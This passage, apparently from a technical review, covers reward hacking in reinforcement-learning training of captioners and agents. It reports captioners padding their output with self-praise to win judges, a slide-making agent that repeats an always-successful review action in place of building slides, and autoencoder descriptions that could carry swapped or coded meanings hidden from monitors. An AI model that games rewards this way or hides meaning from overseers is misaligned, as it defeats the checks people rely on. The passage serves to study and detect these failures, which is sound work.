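Counting matches ignores how large the differences are. If each text from the collapsed policy scored 0.3 higher under its own photograph, all three would match, although the texts would be as empty as before. Wang and colleagues therefore also use a continuous measure. They take each text's score under its true input and subtract the logarithm of its average probability over all the inputs. The result averages 1.10 for the healthy policy and about 0 for the collapsed one. The extra 0.3 would raise the collapsed policy's average only to 0.19. In practice, they also divide by the length of the text and rescale the result to make it steadier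 during training.

The continuous measure cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of inputs. With three photographs the maximum is 1.10, which the healthy policy has already reached. "A dog on a beach" would get the maximum score in a batch with no other dog or beach, and a far more detailed caption could not score higher. Using a batch of similar photographs makes the test harder to pass with a vague caption.

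The test can also miss generic passages within specific outputs. For example, the captioner trained on CLIP similarity added stray endings to otherwise distinctive captions.

### How well input dependence predicts performance

Wang and colleagues trained agents on tasks such as grid puzzles, mathematics problems and web shopping. In a run without their remedy, the share of matches fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. They attribute this to small differences in reward, which let penalties that don't depend on the input dominate the updates.

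Across runs that differed in the strength of the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and the paper's own filtering method, task success had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the continuous measure of input dependence and between −0.11 and −0.14 with the entropy measures.

The rank correlation of 0.39 is modest evidence. It accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking, and it is the highest figure among several related measures. Wang and colleagues don't state how many runs they compared, and a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with 20 runs but almost certainly not with 100.

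Their other experiments gave mixed results. In one, they trained four agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, each using only inputs with a certain level of reward variation. The two agents with the higher success rates (21.1% and 19.5%) also had the higher input dependence (0.95 and 0.93). The other two succeeded about 11% of the time and had input dependence of 0.81 and 0.73.

A larger set of Sokoban runs shows no such pattern. The most successful run, at 45%, had the lowest share of matches, 0.36, while the least successful, at 16%, had the highest, 0.91. Across the 12 distinct settings, the rank correlation is about −0.16. The shares come from the step at which each run performed best, so they don't show what happened later. But the run with a share of 0.91 later collapsed and the run with 0.36 did not, which is the opposite of what should happen if a low share is an early warning of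 collapse.

The test can still detect outputs that ignore their inputs. A share of matches near chance means that the policy's own probabilities barely distinguish the true input from the others, whatever the success rate. The mixed results concern a different claim, that more input dependence means better performance. An agent's written reasoning could differ greatly from puzzle to puzzle and still lead to bad moves. Input dependence and performance should be more closely linked for a captioner, since a caption that doesn't depend on the image can't describe it.

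### Fixed texts as a control

One simple check is to give the judge the same fixed text for every input and compare that text's average score with the average for real descriptions. If the fixed text scores higher, the reward favors it even before training. Good texts to try include an empty answer, a paragraph of self-praise and the final text of any earlier run that collapsed. Researchers showed in 2024 that a constant response could win automatic benchmarks for language models.

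The same control helps interpret test scores. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from spatial tasks and tested three models. On a task about connected colors, all three answered 0 every time and scored 51%. On a task about visible floors, they answered 3 every time and scored 43%. A model that scored 51% on the first task with the images might therefore have learned nothing from them.

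The layout of a test can have a similar effect. Average accuracy rose by 39 percentage points when a question about volume became a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was always the middle of five options. A program that always chose the middle option would have scored 100%.

A fixed-text control tests only the texts someone thought to try. The policies Li and colleagues trained against General-Verifier, for example, exploited a weakness that the fixed texts had barely revealed. Repeating the control during training, with the policy's own most frequent phrases as the fixed texts, would catch some of these weaknesses.

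### Scoring outputs against the wrong inputs

A team can shuffle the inputs to check for stock text without having to guess its wording. The judge scores each output once with its own input and once with another input from the batch, and the team records the average gap between the two scores.

In the earlier dog and train example, the untrained policy's captions score an average of 0.68 on their own photograph and 0.52 on the other one. By the time the stock sentence makes up 99.6% of outputs, both averages are 0.80. The reward has risen by 0.12, but the gap between the two averages has shrunk from 0.16 to almost zero. Tracking this gap requires one extra judgment per output.

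A small gap between scores with the correct images and scores with shuffled ones can mean that either the policy or the judge is ignoring the images. Scoring a set of captions known to be accurate can distinguish these cases. If their scores fall when the images are shuffled but the policy's scores don't, the policy is ignoring its input. If neither set of scores falls, the judge isn't using the images.

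Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LookBack*, ran a shuffled test on a model's confidence in its own text, a kind of score some teams have used as a reward. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, wrote 25 descriptions of each image, and the researchers selected the one with the highest confidence. They then measured how well the objects in the selected description matched those in the image. Random selection scored 71.52, and selection by confidence scored 73.53. When they recalculated confidence for the same descriptions using a random image instead of the right one, selection by confidence scored 73.64. The small benefit of selecting by confidence therefore did not depend on having the right image when confidence was calculated.

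On short questions about images, using the wrong image removed about half the benefit, so the confidence score depended at least partly on the image. Cho and colleagues also found that confidence was above average on words such as articles and pronouns and below average on nouns, adjectives and numerals. This fits the earlier prediction that a confidence reward would push a captioner towards generic text, although they didn't train a policy on that reward.

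A test that keeps the outputs fixed examines only the scorer. LLaVA had the right image when it wrote the descriptions, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the images.

### Giving the policy the wrong input

To examine the policy itself, one must change its input and have it write again. *Same Reward, Different Skills* replaced the images with blank gray ones. The accuracy of the models trained without captions fell to exactly zero, so their correct answers had depended on the images. The paper also reports a control in which a model was trained entirely on gray images and tested on real ones. This control measures how much of the improvement came from seeing images during training, which testing a finished model cannot do.

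What replaces the input can change the conclusion. In *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, Wang (2026) tested a 3B vision-language model on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions before and after fine-tuning it on example answers. Each question appeared with its own image, with another question's image and with no image.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right image | 51.70% | 52.80% |
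| Accuracy with another image | 31.25% | 34.55% |
| Accuracy with no image | 36.45% | 36.20% |
| Lead of the right image over another image | 20.45 points | 18.25 points |
| Lead of the right image over no image | 15.25 points | 16.60 points |

Comparing only with missing images would have suggested that the model had come to rely on images slightly more, while comparing only with swapped images would have suggested that it relied on them slightly less. Both changes are small enough to be sampling noise. The share of answers that changed when the image changed fell more clearly, by 5.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.0).

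One question was what a panel of a medical image showed, and the correct answer was hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Before fine-tuning, the model gave that answer only with the right image. Afterwards, it also gave that answer with the wrong image, and even with no image it stated that the image showed hydrocephalus. An accuracy test using the right image would have marked the model correct both before and after fine-tuning.

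These changes came from imitating example answers. A later round of GRPO on the same model barely changed its accuracy or its use of the images, so the experiment illustrates how to measure the problem but doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it.

For captions, a team would check whether the texts for different images differ more than repeated captions of one image. The repeated captions are needed as a baseline because the policy samples its words at random, so captions vary somewhat even when the image stays the same.

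### Independent evaluators

An evaluator not used in training can reveal that the reward has gone wrong. Huang and colleagues' GPT-4.1 comparisons exposed the self-praising captioners this way. For their 7B models, they repeated the comparison at several points during training, which would also show roughly when a collapse began.

The evaluator can share the judge's weaknesses, just as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted some empty answers. Having the evaluator compare the new output directly with the untrained model's output reduces this risk, because it would then have to prefer a stock text to an actual description.

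Automatic measures and people can also disagree about the same outputs. Cho and colleagues compared their new scoring method with the confidence score on 50 images for which the two had selected different descriptions. On an automatic measure based on matching objects, each method won on 13 images and they tied on 24. People preferred the new method's choice in 50% of their judgments and the confidence score's choice in 35%.

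A low win rate doesn't identify the cause either. An evaluator could prefer the old captions because the new ones are generic, too short or false, so someone still has to read the new captions.

### Length, format and divergence

Teams usually record output length anyway, and a sudden change in it is a good reason to look at the outputs. Length can move in either direction. Answers shrank in the "Thought Process:" run, while captions grew long under one of Xing and colleagues' judges.

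A gradual decline in length is weaker evidence that a policy ignores its input. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning grew shorter in all eight sets of training runs they examined, and they describe this as a sign of template collapse. But one of the eight used their filtering method, which they report preserved input dependence, so a policy that still responds to its input can also produce shorter text. Correct formatting doesn't show that a policy uses its input either, because some of their runs kept near-perfect formatting while input dependence was low.

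Divergence from the starting model rose sharply in both the "Thought Process:" run and the run that ended in "1". Divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not whether it has improved. In the example with two photographs, shifting almost all the probability to the stock sentence, which started at 1%, produces a divergence of about 4.6, as would shifting it to an accurate caption that also started at 1%.

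*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far new responses lie from the starting model's responses inside the reward model. The reward model turns each response into a list of numbers before scoring it, and the lists for the starting model's responses form a cluster. Distance from this cluster is measured relative to its spread in each direction. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay much farther away than normal ones. This method could flag unusual text without knowing what wording to look for, but it requires access to the reward model's internal numbers. A response can also be unusual without being generic.

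### Reading outputs side by side

The easiest check is to read the outputs for 10 or 20 different inputs side by side. Self-praise and stray endings such as "motion" are easy to spot this way. Reading many outputs for a single input is much less useful, because under template collapse they differ in wording and can seem normal.

In a stricter version, a reader matches outputs to images without being told which belong together. This replaces the policy's probabilities in the matching test with a person's judgment, so differences too slight for the reader to notice don't count.

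Small samples can miss rare failures. If a policy writes stock text for 5% of its inputs, a random sample of 20 outputs has a 36% chance of containing no stock text. Stock text tends to appear first on hard inputs, so a sample with many crowded images, dense charts or difficult questions is more likely to include it.

### Distinctive but false outputs

An output can identify its input and still be false. If a photograph shows a brown dog on a beach, the caption "a brown dog chasing a red frisbee on a beach" can be matched to it in a varied batch even if there is no frisbee. It would pass the matching test and score worse with a shuffled image.

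The matching test is especially permissive because the policy scores its own outputs. A captioner that described every dog as a train and every train as a dog would get a perfect score, since each caption would still be most probable under the photograph that prompted it. Mutual information wouldn't detect this error either, because it stays the same when each output is replaced by another, as long as distinct outputs remain distinct.

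Evidence that the model used the image doesn't show that its output is accurate either. Cho and colleagues measured how much of the model's attention, the weighting it gives to different parts of its input, went to the image as it wrote each word. In one case, the model was asked whether some stuffed animals were bigger than a baby. Its attention to the image was high for the words naming the animals and the baby, and for the comparison between them, but its answer was wrong. Finding such errors requires checking each claim against the input.

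## Do rewards that test what a description conveys solve the problem?

A monitor can show that a captioner has stopped describing its images, but it doesn't change the reward the captioner gets for doing so. Several teams have changed the reward instead, so that a caption scores well only if it tells a reader something about the image. Stock text generally scores poorly under these rewards. They are less effective at discouraging false details and useless extra sentences, and one training run collapsed even though its reward included a test of what the caption conveyed.

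### Questions answered from the caption alone

Xing and colleagues replaced the judge's opinion with an exam. Their method, CapRL, works like this:

1. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-72B looks at each image and writes five multiple-choice questions about it.
2. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, tries each question four times with the image and four times without it. The team keeps only the questions that it usually gets right with the image and wrong without it. About 75,000 images remain.
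3. During training, the captioner describes an image without seeing the questions.
4. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which can't process images, reads the caption and answers N questions drawn at random from those for the image, with the options shuffled each time.
5. The caption's reward is the number of correct answers divided by N.

The filter in step 2 matters because a reader can guess the answers to some questions, such as the color of a fire engine, without using the caption. Suppose a reader could guess half the questions correctly 80% of the time and had to choose at random among four options for the rest. A stock caption that mentioned nothing in the image would then get an average reward of 0.525. Removing the guessable half lowers this to 0.25. The reader's prompt lowers it further by adding a fifth option, that the caption doesn't contain the answer. This option is never correct in training,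 so a reader that follows its instructions gives a stock caption a reward of 0.

To test the filter, Xing and colleagues trained a captioner on 20,000 images with questions it had rejected. This captioner scored 1.1 points lower on average than one trained on questions that passed, but training did not collapse. They point out that the filter is strict, so many rejected questions gave little hint of their answers. Subtracting the group average in GRPO may also have helped, since it cancels the credit for any question that the reader gets right whatever the caption says.

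A guessable question can still discourage description when the captioner is unsure. If the reader would guess a color correctly 80% of the time, a captioner that names the right color only 60% of the time earns more reward by leaving it out. The filter and the fifth option make stock text worthless, but they also encourage the captioner to guess. Leaving the color out then earns nothing and a wrong color earns no less, so naming a color is worthwhile however unsure the captioner is.

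Training needs few questions per image. A captioner trained with one question per image averaged 48.0 on five benchmarks, compared with 48.5 for three questions and 40.6 before training. Since the captioner never sees the question, it can't describe only the part of the image that the reward depends on.

### Tests like and unlike the reward

Training raised the 3B captioner's average from 39.9 to 48.3 on the same 11 benchmarks that Xing and colleagues used for their judge-trained models. This matched the untrained 72B model and exceeded the 42.5 reached by the better of the two judge-trained models. The trained 3B captioner beat the 72B model on infographics, 64.8 to 60.8, but trailed it on MathVerse, a test of visual mathematics, 36.4 to 39.9.

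This evaluation closely resembles the reward, since in both, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers questions using only the caption. The result shows that the training carried over to new images and questions, but not that the captions would match the 72B model's in human ratings or on a different kind of test.

Results on other tests are more mixed. Xing and colleagues trained new vision-language models on captions and measured how well those models answered questions about images. *CCCaption* had Qwen3-VL-32B compare captions with those of three other models, and Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare captions in pairs.

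| Test | Baseline | CapRL captions |
|---|---|---|
| New model trained on captions of DenseFusion images, average score | 57.1 (the collection's own captions) | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B's comparisons, where 0 means as many wins as losses | −6.9 (untrained captioner) | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1's comparisons with the untrained captioner, PixMoCap | 50% (no change) | 59.4% |
| GPT-4.1's comparisons with the untrained captioner, DenseFusion | 50% (no change) | 45.4% |
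| GPT-4.1's comparisons with human captions, PixMoCap | 34.0% (untrained captioner) | 34.4% |

The question-answering reward improved captions on most of these tests, but none of them puts the 3B captioner level with a 72B model.

### Why praise survived

Huang and colleagues also noticed that the CapRL captioner often ended captions with praise for the caption itself. One such ending begins, "This detailed description should provide a pure text model with sufficient information".

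A mostly grounded reward can fail to discourage a sentence of generic praise. Suppose two captions of one image are identical except that one ends with the praise. If the reader gives the same answers to both, they get the same reward, and GRPO doesn't favor either one. A caption containing only praise would get almost no reward, but adding praise after a good description doesn't lower the reward. The praise can therefore persist at whatever rate the starting model wrote it, or become more common if it happens to appear in captions that score well for other reasons.

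The phrase "a pure text model" also appears in the padded chart caption that Xing and colleagues' captioner wrote after training on the Qwen judge's scores. Two different rewards are unlikely to have produced the same odd phrase independently, so the phrase and the habit may both come from the captioning instruction or the starting model.

The reward might also slightly favor the praise. When a caption lacks the answer, the reader should choose the fifth option and score 0. If a sentence claiming that the description is sufficient led the reader to pick one of the other four instead, the reader would be right about a quarter of the time. Nobody has tested this, although removing the praise from a few hundred captions and scoring them again would test it.

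Yang and colleagues added their length term in the successor, CapRL++, to stop captioners from padding captions to cover more questions. The term does little to discourage praise, because one extra sentence rarely takes a caption past the 2,048-token limit. A small penalty for every token would make a caption with added praise score lower than the same caption without it, but would also discourage true details that no question covers.

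### Criteria written from the image

Huang and colleagues' RubiCap checks captions against a list of criteria instead of asking questions. Five vision-language models first describe each image. Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives the image, the five descriptions and a caption from the model to be trained. It accepts a detail as true if at least three of the five descriptions include it. It then writes a pass-or-fail criterion for each accepted detail that the model's caption missed or got wrong.

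Each criterion has a weight of 3 if it covers a critical failure, such as misidentifying the main subject, 2 if it covers an important gap, and 1 if it covers a minor one. During training, a text-only 7B judge checks every new caption against these criteria. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the caption passes divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A caption that passes criteria with weights of 3 and 1 but fails one with a weight of 2 earns 4/6, or about 0.67.

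A stock text fails every criterion that requires a detail, such as identifying a red bicycle in the foreground, the example in Gemini's instructions. But it would pass a criterion that only forbids a mistake, such as "does not call the blowtorch a lamp", so a list of mostly prohibitions would reward uninformative descriptions.

Gemini writes the criteria once, from captions by the untrained model, so they don't cover mistakes that first appear during training. Writing the criteria for 50,000 images cost about $628, but Huang and colleagues expect that rewriting them throughout training would be far more expensive and slow every step. The judge also isn't given the image, so an invented detail lowers the reward only if it conflicts with a criterion.

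In practice, the captions improved on several kinds of tests. On PixMoCap, the 7B model's win rate against human captions rose from 54.0% to 67.4%. When GPT-5.4 scored captions from five sources, the RubiCap model received the lowest penalty for invented content, so the second gap caused no visible harm in one pass of training. Human annotators preferred the RubiCap model's captions to those of Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 61% of comparisons. This human preference is the strongest evidence for any reward of this kind because it doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

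The trained 3B captioner beat its untrained version more often when the criteria came from several models' descriptions of the images. It won 58.2% of comparisons with one description, 65.2% with three, and 67.6% with five. Telling Gemini to concentrate on the captioner's failures raised the win rate from 63.4% to 69.0%, but this gain is less certain because the tests are noisy.

Much of the benefit came from the criteria rather than from reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the 3B model rewrote its own captions to satisfy the criteria and then learned to imitate the rewritten versions. It won 64.0% of comparisons with the untrained model, while RubiCap won 68.6%. Training by imitation uses no reward that the model could exploit.

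Huang and colleagues also compared RubiCap directly with CapRL. Their 3B captioner won 62% of the comparisons on PixMoCap and 59% on DenseFusion, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Both leads are larger than chance would explain, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward because the two captioners trained on different images, and RubiCap's came from the same collections as the test images. GPT-4.1 may also have marked CapRL's captions down for the praise they contained.

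### Picking out the right image

Another way to test a caption is to have a model use it to find the image it describes among several others. Captioning researchers were already using such retrieval rewards in 2018. If s(x, y) is the model's score for how well image x matches caption y, a common form of the reward is

r(x, y) = log [exp s(x, y) / Σ exp s(x′, y)]

where the sum runs over all the images in the set. Any part of the score that depends only on the text appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Retrieval therefore does much the same job as subtracting a caption's reward on another image. A stock text that fits every image equally well leads to the right one only by chance, or 1% of the time in a set of 100.

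Retrieval also has the drawbacks of that subtraction. A description gets no reward for true details that all the images share, and an invented detail can raise its reward if it sets the image apart. Such a detail helps more when the set is filled with similar images.

Later results support this. Gaur and colleagues found in 2024 that training captioners on retrieval tends to make their captions less faithful to the images. The stray endings under the CLIP reward suggest that a retrieval reward alone also does little to preserve good sentences, since a search model can match a caption to its image without them.

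### Separate rewards for coverage and truth

If a question-answering reward does not penalize guessing, captions should become less accurate as training goes on. *CCCaption* reports that correctness did fall markedly late in training, while the reward kept rising. But the effect on the finished CapRL captioner was small. Its average correctness over nine benchmarks was 66.9, compared with 67.8 for the model it started from, and its correctness on charts rose from 61.7 to 63.9.

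The remedy in *CCCaption* is to reward truth separately. For completeness, several models write questions about each image, about ten on average, and a judge tries to answer them from the caption. For correctness, the caption is broken into at most five short claims, and a vision-language model rates how well the image supports each one. The total reward is

R = α × completeness + (1 − α) × correctness

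The reward for a stock caption depends on α, the weight on completeness as opposed to correctness. "An indoor scene with several objects" might answer no questions but contain no false claims, so it would score 0 for completeness and 1 for correctness. Suppose a detailed caption scores 0.8 for completeness and 0.9 for correctness. It gets a higher reward than the stock caption only if α is above 1/9.

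The paper sets α to 0.05. Taken literally, that gives the vague sentence 0.95 and the detailed caption 0.895, so the reward would favor vagueness. The paper justifies the low value by saying that false claims are rare, which would make more sense if the small weight applied to correctness. With the weights reversed, the vague sentence would get 0.05 and the detailed caption 0.805. The trained captioner did not become vague, and its captions let a reader answer 52.8% of test questions, up from 50.1% before training.

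The paper also reports results for the captioner trained on each reward alone. The table shows how many questions a reader could answer from the captions and how well the images supported the captions' claims.

| Reward | OCRBench (text in images), questions | OCRBench, claims | ChartQA, questions | ChartQA, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.2 | 82.3 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 65.8 |
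| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 | 71.6 | 68.1 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

On OCRBench, training only for correctness made the captions much less informative, which is the expected drift towards safe statements. The paper concludes that each reward alone harms the other quality, but on ChartQA either reward alone raised both measures. Oddly, training only for completeness lowered the number of OCRBench questions answered. Combining the two rewards still gave the most informative captions on both benchmarks.

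The correctness score is an average over claims, so without a limit on how many claims the judge checks, a captioner could raise the score by adding obvious ones. One false claim among five gives a score of 0.8, but adding five obvious claims would raise it to 0.9 if the judge checked all ten. Limiting the judge to five claims prevents this but leaves some claims in a long caption unchecked.

### Comparing captions claim by claim

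*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses a reference caption to decide what to check, but lets the image settle who is right. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, lists the differences between the new caption and the reference. It checks each difference against the image and records any error by either caption, including the omission of a detail. Errors have weights of 1, 1.25 or 1.6, depending on their severity. If the judge finds D differences and the new caption's errors have a total weight of E, one version of the reward is

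R = 1 − E / (1.6 × D)

Suppose the reference mentions ten details that a stock text omits. If the judge rates each omission a minor error, the stock text scores 1 − 10/16, or 0.375. If the judge rates them all severe, it scores 0. A detailed caption with two severe errors among ten differences scores 0.8. A second version of the reward also accounts for the reference's errors, so the captioner can increase its reward by being more accurate than the reference.

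A vague caption contradicts nothing, so the judge might find no differences. If that earned full marks, a model could maximize its reward by being vague. The paper instead assigns a neutral reward in this case, which discourages vagueness as long as accurate captions usually earn more. The judge also counts repetition and needless hedging as errors, and captions with too many phrases such as "possibly" receive a further penalty.

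The earlier judge experiments left open whether a stronger judge would help. The paper's baselines suggest that it may prevent an absurd stock text but still reward saying less. A 32B captioner was trained on overall scores from 0 to 10, which the same Gemini model gave with the image in view. This model was far stronger than the judges used to train the self-praising captioners. The paper describes no self-praise, but the captions became much shorter, with fewer invented details and more omitted facts. On a public captioning test, the average fell from 69.5 before reinforcement learning to 67.9 when the judge had a reference and 65.8 when it didn't. Without a reference, the score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1.

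The second version of the claim-by-claim reward raised the average to 71.5, while the version in the formula left it almost unchanged at 69.3. Neither version removes the trade-off between including more facts and avoiding invented ones. When all errors had equal weight, captions from the model trained with the second version contained an average of 2.18 invented details and omitted 0.49 facts. A steeper scale of weights than the default changed those averages to 1.32 invented details and 0.92 omitted facts.

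The reward also depends on what the reference includes. If the new caption and the reference share a mistake, the judge has no difference to examine. This is a realistic risk because Gemini wrote the references and the captioner had first learned to imitate Gemini's captions. The judge also makes mistakes. Three human experts checked about 300 of the judge's labels and agreed with 87% of them, and the judge's counts matched GPT-5.2's less closely for missing facts than for invented details.

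### Criteria from an adversarial critic

RubiCap's criteria stay fixed while the captioner changes. RLAC, a method from 2025, trains a critic alongside the policy so that the criteria adapt as the policy changes. For each output, the critic proposes a criterion that the output is likely to fail, and a separate validator checks whether it does. The policy is rewarded if the output passes, and the critic is rewarded if it fails.

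The critic could easily make a stock caption fail by naming almost any visible object, since the caption would not mention it. If the policy then learned to list objects but made up their colors, the critic would gain by asking about colors.

The validator is the weak point because both models can exploit its mistakes. If it wrongly rejects accurate descriptions of reflections, the critic can earn rewards by asking about reflections in every image. If it accepts any confident statement about the background, the policy can learn to make such statements. RLAC was developed for factual writing and code, where reference material or a test case can often show whether the output meets a criterion. Captions would need a validator that reliably checks a single claim against an image, which is easier than scoring a whole caption but still depends on a model's judgment.

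### A review action that always succeeded

*Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) trained a 7B model to make slide presentations, using a reward that included a test of what the slides conveyed. A language model read the finished slides and tried to recover the original brief, including its topic, audience and main themes. This test made up a fifth of the quality score, and the rest covered structure, rendering, appearance and content.

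The model worked by calling tools, for example to search the web, create a slide or review the deck. The reward for each call was the resulting change in the quality score, plus 0.01 if the call succeeded. Reviewing the deck always succeeded, even when there were no slides.

After 200 training steps, the model finished 46 of 48 test presentations and had an average quality of 0.724, up from 0.544 before training. After 300 steps, it took two useful actions and then reviewed the deck for the remaining 33 turns. After 1,000 steps, it reviewed the deck on all 35 turns, produced no slides, and collected a total reward of 0.35.

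That total is less than a good presentation would have earned. A deck with a quality of 0.724 earns about 0.724 from the quality changes and another 0.1 for finishing. So over a whole presentation, the grounded reward was large enough to exceed the reward from the stock action.

The rewards during training looked different, with −2 for an output that the system couldn't parse and −1 for a failed tool call. The average training reward began at about −0.95, so many early attempts must have failed. The logged training rewards never rise above 0, the value that Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute to successful reviews. Reviewing an empty deck was therefore among the model's highest-scoring actions in training. Each training output was also limited to 1,024 tokens, which may have been too short for the value of a finished presentation to count.

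The group size further favored the safe action. With only two outputs per group, GRPO ignores the size of the gap between their scores. Suppose creating a slide earned 0.5 on four attempts in ten and −1 on the other six. It would score lower than a review six times in ten, so training would favor the review. Raising the reward for a successful slide to 5 would bring the average reward for trying to 1.4, but an attempt would still score lower than a review six times in ten.

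The training reward didn't reveal the failure, since it rose from about −0.95 to roughly −0.1 as the model stopped making slides. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute the failure to the 0.01 bonus, the group size of two and the lack of a KL penalty, but they didn't test these causes separately. They recommend penalizing actions that only report on the deck, or reducing the reward each time the model repeats one. Removing the bonus alone might not have been enough, since the model could still have avoided the penalty for a failed call by reviewing the deck.

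## Does rewarding reconstruction of the input keep descriptions true?

A reconstruction reward covers the whole input, because a second model has to rebuild the input from the description, whereas a question-answering reward checks only what its questions cover. The most closely studied example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026 to describe what is happening inside a language model. A stock description earns no reward in this setup. But the reward doesn't directly favor truth either, and most claims in the descriptions have no support in the text that the model was processing.

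### Two models and one loss

Each layer of a language model produces an activation for every token it processes. In Qwen2.5-7B an activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. It can encode the topic of the text or the words likely to come next, but people can't read it directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their two models from copies of the one they wanted to study. The verbalizer, which writes the description, receives the activation in place of one word of its prompt. The reconstructor receives only the description and rebuilds the activation from it. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the rebuilt activation, the loss is

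L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the two lists, averaged over activations and descriptions. The verbalizer's reward for a description falls as this distance grows. For the open models, the team trained the verbalizer with GRPO. The reconstructor trains at the same time, by ordinary regression on the verbalizer's latest descriptions, so the model that scores the descriptions keeps changing along with the model that writes them.

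The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the loss from guessing the average every time.

### Why a stock description earns nothing

If every activation gets the same description, the reconstructor must return the same list, c, every time. Its loss is then

average of ‖h − c‖² = average of ‖h − h̄‖² + ‖h̄ − c‖²

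The best choice of c is the average activation, which makes the last term zero. The loss then equals the denominator of the FVE, so the score is 0. Any other constant gives a score below 0.

Suppose there are only four texts, and each activation has two numbers: (1, 0) for a recipe, (0, 1) for a football report, (−1, 0) for a tax form and (0, −1) for a star chart. The average activation is (0, 0).

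| What the verbalizer writes | Best rebuild of the recipe's activation | Loss | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text for all four | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| "Recipe or football" for two, "tax or astronomy" for the others | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The right topic for each | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which original and rebuilt activations must both have length 1. The average of different activations of length 1 is shorter than 1, so the reconstructor can't return it, and a constant description scores slightly below 0. If the average had length 0.9, the score would be about −0.05.

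A specific description earns more reward than a stock one only if the reconstructor can interpret it. An untrained reconstructor might turn an accurate description into something further from the target than the average activation, so the stock text would earn more. A supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning avoids this by bringing the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8 in the systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated.

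The reward should also discourage the self-praise that remained at the end of some captions under a question-answering reward. Descriptions have a length limit, so a sentence that is the same every time takes up room that the verbalizer could use to reduce the loss.

### Swapped labels

The four texts also show that a verbalizer can earn the reward with false descriptions. It could give each text the label of another one, and a reconstructor that had learned to undo the swap would still recover the original text.

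| Text | Accurate label | Swapped label | Activation rebuilt from the swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Recipe | Football | (1, 0) |
| Football report | Football | Tax | (0, 1) |
| Tax form | Tax | Astronomy | (−1, 0) |
| Star chart | Astronomy | Recipe | (0, −1) |

Every label is false, yet the loss is 0 and the FVE is 1, just as with accurate labels. There are 24 ways to assign four labels to four texts without repeating one. All 24 allow perfect reconstruction, but only one is entirely true, and in nine every label is false. Mutual information is also the same for all 24.

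Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the same for whole texts. Suppose a rule σ replaces each possible description with a different one and never maps two descriptions to the same one. If the verbalizer applies σ to its descriptions and the reconstructor undoes σ before rebuilding the activations, every rebuilt activation is the same as before. A score that depends only on the original and rebuilt activations therefore cannot show whether the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

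### What holds words to their ordinary meanings

Two parts of the training are supposed to prevent such swaps. For the warm-up, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm-up, the reconstructor produces a football-like activation when it reads the word "football", so a verbalizer that began swapping labels would lose reward unless the reconstructor changed with it.

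The second part is a KL penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it was after the warm-up. The penalty discourages gibberish but, as with captions, does little to prevent plausible false details.

The warm-up proved necessary, because in some early runs without it the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. Reconstruction training also hardly corrected a bad warm-up in an experiment that Denamganaï cites. There, other researchers started an autoencoder from deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal autoencoder, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

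Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. These results make a code based on exact wording unlikely, but the tests would not necessarily expose swapped meanings. If "football" stood for recipes, a reconstructor that responded to word meanings would treat the French word for "football" as standing for recipes too.

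A reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer gives a better test, since it couldn't have learned a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used one on small autoencoders trained on artificial stories and market scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor trained with it developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. With the independent reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

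The released autoencoders look better. Denamganaï had the reconstructors for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B each compare the other model's descriptions with candidate accounts of a conversation. Using Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor picked out the true accounts as well as Qwen's own did. Using Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's when the accounts kept their original wording, but not when they were paraphrased.

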